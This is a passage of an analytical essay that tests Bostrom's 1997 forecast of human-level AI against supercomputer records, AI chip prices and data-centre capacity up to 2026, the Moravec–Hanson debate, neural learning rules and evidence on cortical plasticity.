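His main worry was that progress could slow when the chip industry's spending levelled off, "as it sooner or later will". A modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development.

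Moravec discounted warnings about limits because earlier ones had proved wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers wrote many articles predicting that progress would soon end. Solutions already existed in research laboratories, and companies paid to develop them when the need arose. When similar articles appeared in 1996, predicting that electronics had perhaps another decade of progress left, he expected the same thing to happen. The experts' record is a fair reason to doubt such warnings, but it doesn't guarantee that a solution will exist every time.

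Chipmakers continued to use silicon after 2007. They kept shrinking the components on their chips and, from about 2019, mass-produced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Neither gallium arsenide nor the quantum components that Moravec favoured replaced silicon. Of everything on Bostrom's list, parallel processing did the most to raise record computing speeds.

### The record machines from 1997 to 2026

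Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year. Its main test is High-Performance Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. Each machine has a measured speed on this test and a higher theoretical peak. In 2026, the American machine El Capitan had a peak of 2.821 × 10^18 FLOP/s but measured only 1.809 × 10^18, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*.

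The fastest computer in December 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. TOP500's *ASCI Red* page lists a measured speed of 1.338 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a peak of 1.830 × 10^12 for that November. Bostrom's figure of 1.5 × 10^12 is closest to the peak of 1.453 × 10^12 that TOP500 listed in June, before the machine was expanded. Starting from the measured speed would make his dates only two or three months later.

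| List | Fastest machine | Measured FLOP/s | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.34 × 10^12 | |
| November 2000 | ASCI White | 4.94 × 10^12 | 19 |
| June 2005 | BlueGene/L | 1.37 × 10^14 | 11 to 12 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | 12 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10^17 | 17 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 × 10^18 | 24 |

IBM's BlueGene/L, built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass 10^14 FLOP/s, at 1.368 × 10^14 in the June 2005 edition. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first to pass 10^17, at 1.223 × 10^17 in the June 2018 edition. China's Sunway TaihuLight had come close two years earlier, with a peak of 1.25 × 10^17 but a measured speed of 9.3 × 10^16.

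Both dates fall within Bostrom's ranges, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024. Summit's date also falls within the range of 2013 to 2021 that his formula gives for exactly 10^17. If he was instead extrapolating to 2.5 × 10^17, the forecast still holds, because Japan's Fugaku led the list by November 2020 at 4.4 × 10^17.

From November 1997 until BlueGene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s, the measured speed of the fastest computer doubled every 13.6 months on average. The average from the same starting date is 15 months up to when Summit passed 10^17 FLOP/s, and about 17 months up to November 2026, which is still between Bostrom's two doubling times. But growth has slowed with each of the last two machines in the table, and since 2018 it has been slower than his slow case. The newest list, TOP500 (2026), has the same ten leading machines as the June edition, and China's LineShine is still first at 2.198 × 10^18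 FLOP/s.

The slowdown is clearer across the whole list. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), the combined speed of all 500 machines doubled in the year to November 2005. By November 2020, TOP500 (2020) described a flattening curve. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the total rose by only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026. At that rate, it would take eight years to double. Tom's Hardware attributes the slow turnover to AI data centres, which take most of the new hardware and are mostly absent from the ranking.

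The list also omits some government machines. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China was known to have several machines of about 10^18 FLOP/s that it had not submitted. A machine of a given speed may therefore have existed before the list first recorded one.

A record machine can also be faster because it is larger. BlueGene/L used 716 kilowatts in June 2005, while LineShine uses 42,220 kilowatts in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) edition. Measured speed doubled 14 times between the two machines. About six of those doublings came from using 59 times as much electricity, and the other eight came from more computing per watt. Computing per watt therefore doubled about every 31 months, much more slowly than either pace Bostrom used.

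Computing per dollar, his preferred measure, is harder to check because published prices cover different things. Roadrunner, the record machine of 2008, cost $100 million according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy’s ‘Roadrunner’ breaks petaflop*. It delivered about 320 times as much computing per dollar as the $94 million, 3 Tops machine that Bostrom mentioned in 1997, or one doubling every 15 months before adjusting for inflation. These prices support his range for the first decade, though two prices are limited evidence.

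### Blue Gene, promised and delivered

In his postscripts, Bostrom checked progress partly against machines that were still on order. In October 1998 he reported that IBM would install a 10 Tops computer at Lawrence Livermore in 2000 for $85 million, which he judged to be in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. IBM delivered the machine, ASCI White, on time. The November 2000 list gives it a peak speed of 12.3 teraflop/s but a measured speed of only 4.9 (TOP500, 2000). From ASCI Red to ASCI White, peak speed doubled every 13 months, close to Bostrom's fast case, but measured speed doubled every 19 months, slower than his slow case.

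In August 2000 he wrote that hardware seemed to be moving somewhat faster than expected. His example was Blue Gene, a computer IBM was designing to study protein folding, which would exceed 10^15 ops and be ready around 2005. That would have been ahead of his own formula, which reaches 10^15 ops in spring 2007 with 12-month doublings and in January 2012 with 18-month doublings.

By October 2005 the fastest Blue Gene, BlueGene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, about a quarter of the 10^15 Bostrom had expected. He reported this speed in his third postscript and noted that it exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain, but he did not mention his earlier figure. IBM was no longer aiming that high with this model. In *IBM's BlueGene/L tops supercomputer list*, Lehrbaum (2005) reports that in June 2005 the company expected the finished machine to reach about 360 teraflop/s. It was measured at 280.6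 teraflop/s in November.

The first computer to reach 10^15 FLOP/s was another IBM machine, Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It did so on 26 May 2008, according to *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. In TOP500's *June 2008* list, the fastest Blue Gene was still at 478.2 teraflop/s, less than half the speed Bostrom had expected around 2005.

The milestone came about three years later than he had expected in 2000, but within the range of 2007 to 2012 that his formula gives. The trend predicted the date more accurately than the plan for Blue Gene did, so he would have done better not to treat that plan as evidence that progress was ahead of schedule.

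In late 2005, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described BlueGene/L as nearly three times as fast as an average human brain. This comparison treated 10^14 operations per second as the brain's known speed, but that was the lower of Bostrom's two estimates. On the higher estimate, BlueGene/L had less than 1/300 of the speed needed to match the brain.

### How growth continued without faster clocks

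A processor works in steps set by a clock, and for decades processors gained much of their speed from faster clocks. Faster clocks produce more heat, but this stayed manageable because transistors needed less voltage as they shrank. In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough, and clock rates levelled off at a few gigahertz (billions of ticks per second).

The record machines show how little this held them back. ASCI Red had 9,152 processors running at 0.2 gigahertz. Some of Roadrunner's chips ran at 3.2 gigahertz in 2008, but LineShine's run at only 1.55. LineShine is 1.6 million times as fast as ASCI Red because three things increased:

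- its clock is about 8 times as fast
- it has about 1,500 times as many processor cores, the units that carry out instructions
- each core does about 140 times as much arithmetic per tick

Manufacturers had begun adding cores before 2008. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) reports that 56% of the machines on the list that June used four-core chips, and credits these chips with faster growth at all levels of the list.

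Designers also began to pair ordinary processors with chips that do large amounts of simple arithmetic at once. TOP500's page *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes Roadrunner as a hybrid, with ordinary AMD processors attached to an advanced version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. Ten years later, Summit had 4,356 units, each with two ordinary processors and six Nvidia graphics processors. Graphics processors were originally for drawing images, which involves repeating the same calculation for many pixels. That ability also suits them to neural networks. By November 2026, 58% of the machines on the list had graphics processors or similar accelerators, although LineShine has none.

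Bostrom had anticipated the move to parallel machines. In August 2000 he wrote that Blue Gene would get its speed from parallelism rather than from dramatically faster processors.

Adding processors speeds up a computation only if the work divides well among them and data can move between them fast enough. Linpack meets these conditions well. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test in which machines spend much more of their time fetching and exchanging data. LineShine leads that ranking too, but at only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its Linpack speed, so no listed machine has yet reached 10^17 on HPCG. Brain simulations also depend heavily on moving data, so they could run far below the Linpack speed.

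### Why 64-bit and AI speeds cannot be mixed

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks usually work with much less precise numbers, of 16 bits or fewer, and chips with circuits designed for these can do many more operations per second. Companies therefore tend to state the speed of AI chips at low precision, while the main TOP500 ranking measures speed at 64 bits.

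The V100, the chip whose transistors Carlsmith counted, reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s only in low precision. Summit has 26,136 of them, giving it a theoretical low-precision peak of 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 21 times its measured 64-bit speed. Mistaking the first figure for the second would put a projection off by 4.4 doublings, or 4.4 to 6.6 years at Bostrom's two rates. Most of this gap comes from the difference in precision, and the rest is the usual difference between peak and measured speed.

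TOP500 also reports a mixed-precision test, in which a machine does most of the work with low-precision numbers and then corrects the answer. LineShine reaches 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s on this test, 3.6 times its 64-bit result. Tom's Hardware explains that the gain is small because the machine lacks accelerators designed for low precision. Comparing LineShine's mixed-precision speed with ASCI Red's 64-bit speed would shorten the average doubling time since 1997 from 17 months to 15.5.

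Low-precision speed may be the better measure for a brain, since Bostrom allowed only five bits for each signal. A projection could use it if the starting speed was also measured in low precision. ASCI Red's processors had no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic and would have gained little from it. A consistent low-precision record would therefore show faster growth than the 64-bit lists, and would probably put the first machine to reach 10^17 operations per second before 2018.

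## Allowing for the computers AI researchers can use

Most of the computers that held the world speed record from 1997 to 2008 were in American nuclear-weapons laboratories, where nobody was trying to build a general AI. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first computer as fast as a brain and the first one that AI researchers could use. He expected a shorter delay if funding agencies recognized what human-level AI could do.

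Bostrom did not say how he arrived at ten years, but the figure implies a budget for researchers' computers. At his two doubling times, the price of a given speed falls to between 1/1,000 and 1/100 of its original level in ten years, so matching the $94 million machine of 1997 would take roughly $90,000 to $900,000. Many AI researchers of the time worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. If they had kept to $3,000 machines, they would have waited 15 to 22 years for the same speed, so Bostrom was already assuming that funding would improve.

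### How the budget moves the date

The $100 million yardstick in Bostrom's August 2000 postscript is about the price of a record-setting computer, so it allows no delay before AI researchers can use one. He did not withdraw his ten-year allowance for that delay, but the yardstick and the allowance are consistent only if AI researchers get as much money as weapons designers.

Moravec, at the other extreme, said it made little sense to use a rare $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of real humans were available cheaply. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

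Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found this threshold hard to understand. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, and a human-level worker can earn several hundred times that. She put the threshold at $1 million, roughly the value of a machine that does $50-an-hour work around the clock for three years. At the rate she estimated prices were falling, this brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

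The same calculation works for any budget. Starting from the 1997 price of $94 million for 3 × 10^12 ops, and using Bostrom's two doubling times, the dates are:

| Budget | 10^14 ops | 10^17 ops |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2002 to 2005 | 2012 to 2020 |
| $1 million | 2009 to 2015 | 2019 to 2030 |
| $1,000 | 2019 to 2030 | 2029 to 2045 |

Lowering the budget from $100 million to $1,000 delays the date by 17 to 25 years, while using the upper estimate of the brain's speed instead of the lower one delays it by only 10 to 15. The budget therefore affects the date more than the brain estimate does, although Bostrom wrote much less about the budget.

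Moravec's own paper contains a good reason to reject the $1,000 threshold. He noted that robots, unlike animals, can copy what one machine has learned, so a big computer at the factory could do the training and millions of cheap ones could use the result. In that case, an expensive computer can pay for itself long before a human-level "brain" costs $1,000.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Bostrom, relying on Moravec's history, blamed AI's earlier failures on slow computers. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's account the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines.

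In the 1960s, American fear of another surprise like Sputnik, the first satellite, led to funding for computers that cost a few million dollars and ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Military funding fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and AI laboratories spent most of the 1970s using PDP-10 computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it. Many of them bought $100,000 VAX computers, and later $10,000 Sun workstations, which also ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990, a $1,000 personal computer was as fast. After that, AI researchers' machines could get no cheaper, and their power doubled yearly, to 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec thought this growth was why programs had begun to read text, recognise speech and steer cars.

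Bostrom's main point does not depend on this history. The supercomputers of 1990 did about 10^9 calculations a second, so even an AI laboratory that owned one would have had only 1/100,000 of the computing power in his lower estimate for the brain. He used Moravec's account to explain why AI had made so little noticeable progress of any kind.

Failure on such slow machines is weak evidence of how hard the software is to write, but it is no reason to think the software is easy. The argument also depends on human-level AI needing something like 10^14 ops, which the retina calculation could not establish.

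Moravec's best evidence was computer chess, for which IBM, Cray and other companies lent their fastest machines because of the prestige. The rating of the best programs rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credited the rise to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

### Hanson's questions and Moravec's model

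Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, questioned this account on 18 March 1998. He asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any AI researcher. If the median matters, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If the largest matters, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a computer faster than 1 MIPS, and Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, an early type of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

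Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. A few laboratories did receive Connection Machines, but data moved between the processors too slowly for most AI work. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways to run a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk.

Moravec accepted that taking the computers from 99% of AI sites and giving them to the other 1% would have put those sites about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the plan would still work, because a hundredth of the researchers would share a tenth of the money, giving each ten times as much. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 Tops (trillion operations per second) overnight. He still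 thought that, under the conditions of the time, computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

On 28 March he turned his intuition into a model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation, which runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a million times more, and that the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the others brings that forward to year 19, and firing seven-eighths brings it to year 17. If only ten remain, each has a $10 million machine, and AI arrives in year 14.

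Moravec reallocated only the fired researchers' computer budgets. Spending their salaries on hardware too would give the ten remaining researchers about twice as much computing power and save another year.

He did not believe the year 14 result himself. Each date assumes that the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error.

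Hanson called this the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials AI needs, what each costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on computing power and the number of researchers. Economists call such a relationship a production function. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of people.

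Economists have since tried to fill this gap using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra computers achieve nothing without extra researchers, while at values well above 1, computers can largely replace researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a value of 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it in two ways and gets opposite answers. When computing is measured as the total used for research, the estimate is 2.58, which would make Moravec's trade attractive. When it is measured as the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, or zero within the margin of error, and firing researchers to pay for such experiments would soon stop helping. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question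 open, noting that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back AI progress.

### Speed or knowledge

Hanson also doubted that computer speed limited progress in most of AI. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought these fields were limited by computing power. They had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much knowledge a program contained, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount they still had to encode.

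Moravec replied that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three founders of AI, had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data. In April, Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on neural networks, raised the related objection that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would make huge numbers of logical inferences per second, but had achieved little.

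Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has partly supported both of them. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a training method from the 1980s and two gaming graphics cards costing about $500 each, with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 32 bits. An old method began to work well once ordinary researchers had fast, cheap machines, much as Moravec had expected.

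But ASCI Red had exceeded 10^12 FLOP/s, at 64 bits, fifteen years earlier. Even if the Toronto group could have used it in 1997, they would have lacked the 1.2 million labelled photographs they trained their network on. A lack of knowledge, in the form of data, therefore limited even image analysis, which Hanson had listed among the fields limited by speed.

Language models later made rapid progress in the fields he had described as limited by knowledge. They learn from existing text, so nobody has to type in facts one at a time, and faster computers let them learn from more of it. Moravec was right that computing power would strongly affect how fast these fields progressed too, but only after the internet had supplied the text and researchers had found a good way to learn from it.

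The 2012 result came from a small group with cheap equipment, but the most capable systems of the 2020s have come from companies with very large clusters. These companies also hired many more researchers, so their success does not show whether Moravec's plan of firing people to buy machines would work.

### Was ten years the right allowance?

AI researchers had access to each speed at least by the dates in the last column, and some may have had it sooner:

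| Speed | Fastest supercomputer, 64-bit | Ten years later | Available to AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | June 2005 | June 2015 | By April 2015, by the hour |
| 10^15 | May 2008 | May 2018 | 2017, one server, 16-bit |
| 10^17 | June 2018 | June 2028 | 2017, one company, 8-bit |

The first date comes from Grace's estimate that renting computing power cost about $10^-13 per FLOP/s for an hour, or $10 an hour for 10^14 FLOP/s. She did not specify a numerical precision. Researchers could probably have afforded 10^14 FLOP/s earlier. In 2012, 64 of the graphics cards used in Toronto would have reached that speed at 32-bit precision for about $32,000, although dividing one network among that many cards was difficult at the time.

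In 2017, a server with eight of Nvidia's V100 chips, priced at about $150,000, came very close to 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That year, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate practice games for its AlphaZero program. Each chip could do about 9 × 10^13 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so their combined peak was more than 4 × 10^17.

Ten years was therefore a good allowance for the lower estimate of the brain's speed and much too long for the upper one. This is partly because of the lower precision, but mainly because AI research is no longer short of money. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

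### The price of a brain's worth of computing

Nvidia's newest accelerator chip, Rubin, began shipping in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that large buyers will pay $55,000 for each one. Nvidia gives the chip's speed at 4 and 8 bits, and Wccftech lists the speeds at higher precision. Dividing the required speed by the chip's speed and multiplying by $55,000 gives the price of enough chips to match a brain:

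| Precision | Operations per second, one chip | Price of 10^14 | Price of 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 5 × 10^16 | $110 | $110,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | $310 | $310,000 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | $1,400 | $1.4 million |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | $42,000 | $42 million |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | $170,000 | $170 million |

The 8-bit row most closely matches Bostrom's estimate, which allowed five bits per signal. At that precision, one chip's speed is 175 times his lower estimate and about a sixth of his upper one. The 64-bit row is for ordinary arithmetic, and Wccftech lists a speed about six times higher for multiplying 64-bit matrices.

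The price per chip is higher when it includes the equipment needed to run the chips. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a rack of 72 Rubin chips at about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of the whole of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion, including land, buildings and cooling.

| Purchase | Precision | Price of 10^14 | Price of 10^17 |
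|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer on order in 1997 | 64-bit | $3.1 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| H100 chips, 2023 | 8-bit | $1,500 | $1.5 million |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 8-bit | $570 | $570,000 |
| Rubin chips in a full rack, 2026 | 8-bit | $620 | $620,000 |
| Share of the Abilene site, 2026 | 8-bit | $1,500 | $1.5 million |

Moravec's forecast for the 2020s has come true for chips at 8-bit precision. By Epoch AI's figures, 10^14 operations per second cost about $760 with Nvidia's new GB200 chips in late 2024. Buyers were still spending more in total on the older H100 and H200 chips, which cost about $1,460 for the same speed. But nobody can buy just $600 worth of a Rubin rack, and Moravec expected this much computing power in home computers. The prices are also for peak speed, which real programs seldom reach.

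For a simulation that stores every synapse, memory now costs far more than speed. Bostrom left memory out of his estimate because computers had always had about one byte for each operation per second, but a Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, less than 1/50,000 of a byte for each 8-bit operation per second. Storing one byte for each of his 5 × 10^14 synapses would take about 1,700 chips and cost $95 million. Slower memory is cheaper, and a program that works more efficiently than the brain might need much less memory.

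### AI clusters in 2026

Epoch AI measures the size of AI data centres in H100-equivalents, and its *Methodology* defines one as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by the AI company SpaceXAI, as the largest by computing power, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its peak is 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second, enough for 29,000 brains at Bostrom's upper estimate or 29 million at his lower one. The Abilene site was second at 2.0 × 10^21, followed by one that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1.6 × 10^21.

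The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the performance that a dollar buys has doubled only about every 20 months since 2023. About two-thirds of the growth in the largest sites therefore comes from higher spending. In April 1998, a reader named David Villa asked why nobody put big money into supercomputers for AI. Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people thought it would pay off. He hoped that household robots would eventually attract private investment larger than any government programme. Investment on that scale did come, but mainly for software such as chatbots and coding tools.

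These totals are estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment. One research team can rarely use a site's full power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that companies can divide a site among several users and run many jobs on it at once. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor.

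## Finding the software by studying the brain

A computer as fast as a brain needs the right program to be useful, and in 1997 nobody knew how to write one. Bostrom preferred the bottom-up approach, in which the machine learns from experience, because he thought systems such as CYC, whose knowledge people typed in, would hardly convince a sceptic that superintelligence was near. He thought they might still be good for certain practical tasks. In version 1.1, he granted that if typing in knowledge were the only way forward, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI would never arrive.

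Sensory input was the easy part of the plan, since the sensors already existed. In version 1.1, Bostrom thought a single sense would probably be enough, because people born blind or deaf still develop normal intelligence. Robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act on its surroundings. The harder parts were the learning rules and the initial architecture, which is the pattern of connections a network has before it learns anything.

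### Backpropagation

An artificial neural network consists of simple, connected units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a weight. A unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The network learns by changing its weights.

Most networks in 1997 learned by backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made popular in 1986. The method works out how much each weight contributed to a mistake and adjusts the weight accordingly. For example, in a tiny network, an input of 1 might pass through a weight of 0.5 to a middle unit, then through a weight of 0.8 to an output unit. If the units pass on their totals unchanged, the middle unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.6 too low.

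- A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because that weight multiplies a value of 0.5. Its share of the correction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- A small increase in the first weight raises the output by 0.8 times as much, because the change has to pass through the second weight. Its share is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The program then moves each weight by a fraction of its share, say a tenth. The weights become 0.548 and 0.83, and the output rises from 0.4 to about 0.455. Repeating this many times brings the output close to 1. In a network with more layers, the program starts at the output and works backwards, using the results for each layer to calculate those for the layer before it.

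Bostrom wrote that this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training time tended to rise dramatically with size. It also requires the size and direction of the error for every output unit, and he did not see where such detailed feedback would come from in the real world, except in a few well-defined tasks.

### Hebbian learning

He was more hopeful about a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. In the simplest version, the program increases each weight by a fraction of the product of the values at its two ends. If that fraction is again a tenth, the first weight in the network above grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.55, and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, to 0.82. The output rises to 0.451, nearly as much as with backpropagation.

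But the output would have risen by the same amount if the right answer had been 0, because the calculation never uses the right answer. A network can therefore use Hebb's rule to learn, without a teacher, which signals tend to occur together, but the rule alone does not correct mistakes.

In version 1.1, Bostrom called the Hebbian rule "perfectly scaleable", because each weight change involves only two units, however large the network is. The published text says only that it "might also have better scaling properties". He was right to weaken the claim, because backpropagation also scales well by the measure he used in version 1.1. Calculating every weight change for one example takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network on it. Total training time also depends on how many examples the network needs, and he had no figure for that number under either rule.

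He knew that the brain could not learn by Hebb's rule alone. Nobody had explained how the rule could produce some kinds of human learning, such as storing structured facts in long-term memory, a problem he had written about in 1996. He supposed that the brain also learns from rewards, and perhaps by other rules still to be discovered. Still, he thought there might be only two or three rules in total, and that researchers were "not very far from knowing what these rules are".

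### The evidence that little is hard-wired

The initial architecture worried Bostrom more. A newborn's brain already has a structure specified by its genes, and engineers might have to write much of it by hand. The bottom-up approach would be unexpectedly difficult if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit. Bostrom argued this was unlikely, at least for the neocortex, the part of the cortex that does most of the higher-level processing in humans. He relied partly on experiments and partly on a 1997 review by Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, who argued that the developing cortex is largely free of structures for particular subjects.

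**Rewired ferrets.** In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. According to O'Leary's *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (1989), they removed several of the places where fibres from the eye normally end, along with the structure that normally supplies the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. Only a specific population of cells in the retina made the new connections, according to *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992). When the ferrets had grown up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to visual features.

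**Transplanted cortex.** In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. In rodents this area contains barrels, clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker. The transplanted tissue developed barrels too. Bostrom took this to mean that visual cortex can take over functions of the touch area, but the experiment showed only that the tissue could grow the right structure, not that the rats could feel with it.

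In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues had people who had been blind from an early age read Braille while magnetic pulses disrupted activity in their visual cortex. The subjects made more errors, which suggested that they were using visual cortex to process touch.

Bostrom also pointed out that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, even across species. O'Leary reports that all areas have six main layers and the same general scheme of outgoing connections, and that all the basic types of neuron are widespread. A line from the surface to the bottom of the cortex crosses about the same number of neurons almost everywhere, except in the primary visual cortex, where it crosses more. Many differences between areas appear only later in development, partly under the influence of incoming signals. Mice bred for extra whiskers grow extra barrels, but only if enough nerve fibres supply the whisker.

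His last argument was that humans moved ahead of other apes too quickly for much specific content to have evolved in the extra cortex. He considered the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but lack abstract language. He replied that a few simple changes, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, might explain the difference.

The evolutionary argument covers only what humans have beyond other apes. An engineer starting from nothing also has to build whatever apes already had, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Bostrom also acknowledged an exception outside the neocortex. People who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. A machine built on this plan would need some equivalent.

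### A "wild guess" of fifteen years

If the learning rules were few and the inborn structure simple, neuroscientists would only have to understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to use them without copying the biology in detail. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that this would take fifteen years.

He supported the number by pointing to how quickly the field was advancing. Computational neuroscience had barely existed in 1982, and new tools were on the way, including recordings from many electrodes at once, better scanners, more selective drugs and faster computers for simulations. These were reasons to expect progress, but they did not show how much was left to discover. He had no software equivalent of the starting speed, target and doubling time he used for hardware. In August 2000 he noted that software progress is harder to quantify.

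He was not quite consistent about the date either. In the hardware section he wrote that the knowledge for an efficient simulation of the cortex might be available by 2004 to 2008, but he referred readers to the software section, which gives 2012 for the basic principles. An efficient simulation, which replaces groups of 1,000 neurons with simpler programs, probably requires more knowledge than the basic principles, so it should have had the later date. Bostrom was vaguer in version 1.1, where he guessed that programmers could "begin to implement" the principles in fifteen years, and a few paragraphs later wrote that the knowledge might arrive "well within ten, fifteen years".

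### Does cortex really change its job?

Neuroscientists still disagree about what the experiments mean. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reject the idea that one part of the cortex can take over the job of another. They would accept it only if an area received a new kind of input, performed a computation it does not normally perform, and used the result to guide behaviour. They found no convincing case of this, even in early development.

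The rewired ferrets come closest. After surgery directed visual input to their auditory cortex, it developed a map of cells tuned to lines at different angles, as visual cortex does. In a later experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The animals could no longer detect the light through that pathway. Makin and Krakauer object that detecting a light does not require the map of angles, so the ferrets may have used only a general ability to detect signals. But in the same series of tests, the ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although less sharply than with normal vision. That takes more than detecting a light, but it does not test whether they could use the angles.

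Makin and Krakauer attribute the result to the similarity of the two areas, which have much the same basic circuit. They doubt it would carry over to a region with a different layout, such as the prefrontal cortex. Their explanation does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because his approach needs a circuit that can process both sound and light.

Their reading of the Braille experiment is more damaging. The pulses disturbed reading more when aimed at visual cortex than at the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex was only helping with touch. Later experiments showed that pulses over visual cortex also disturb blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have involved language. Such pulses also have effects beyond their target. Sighted people who learn Braille activate a "visual" reading area too, which suggests that blindness strengthens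 connections that everyone has.

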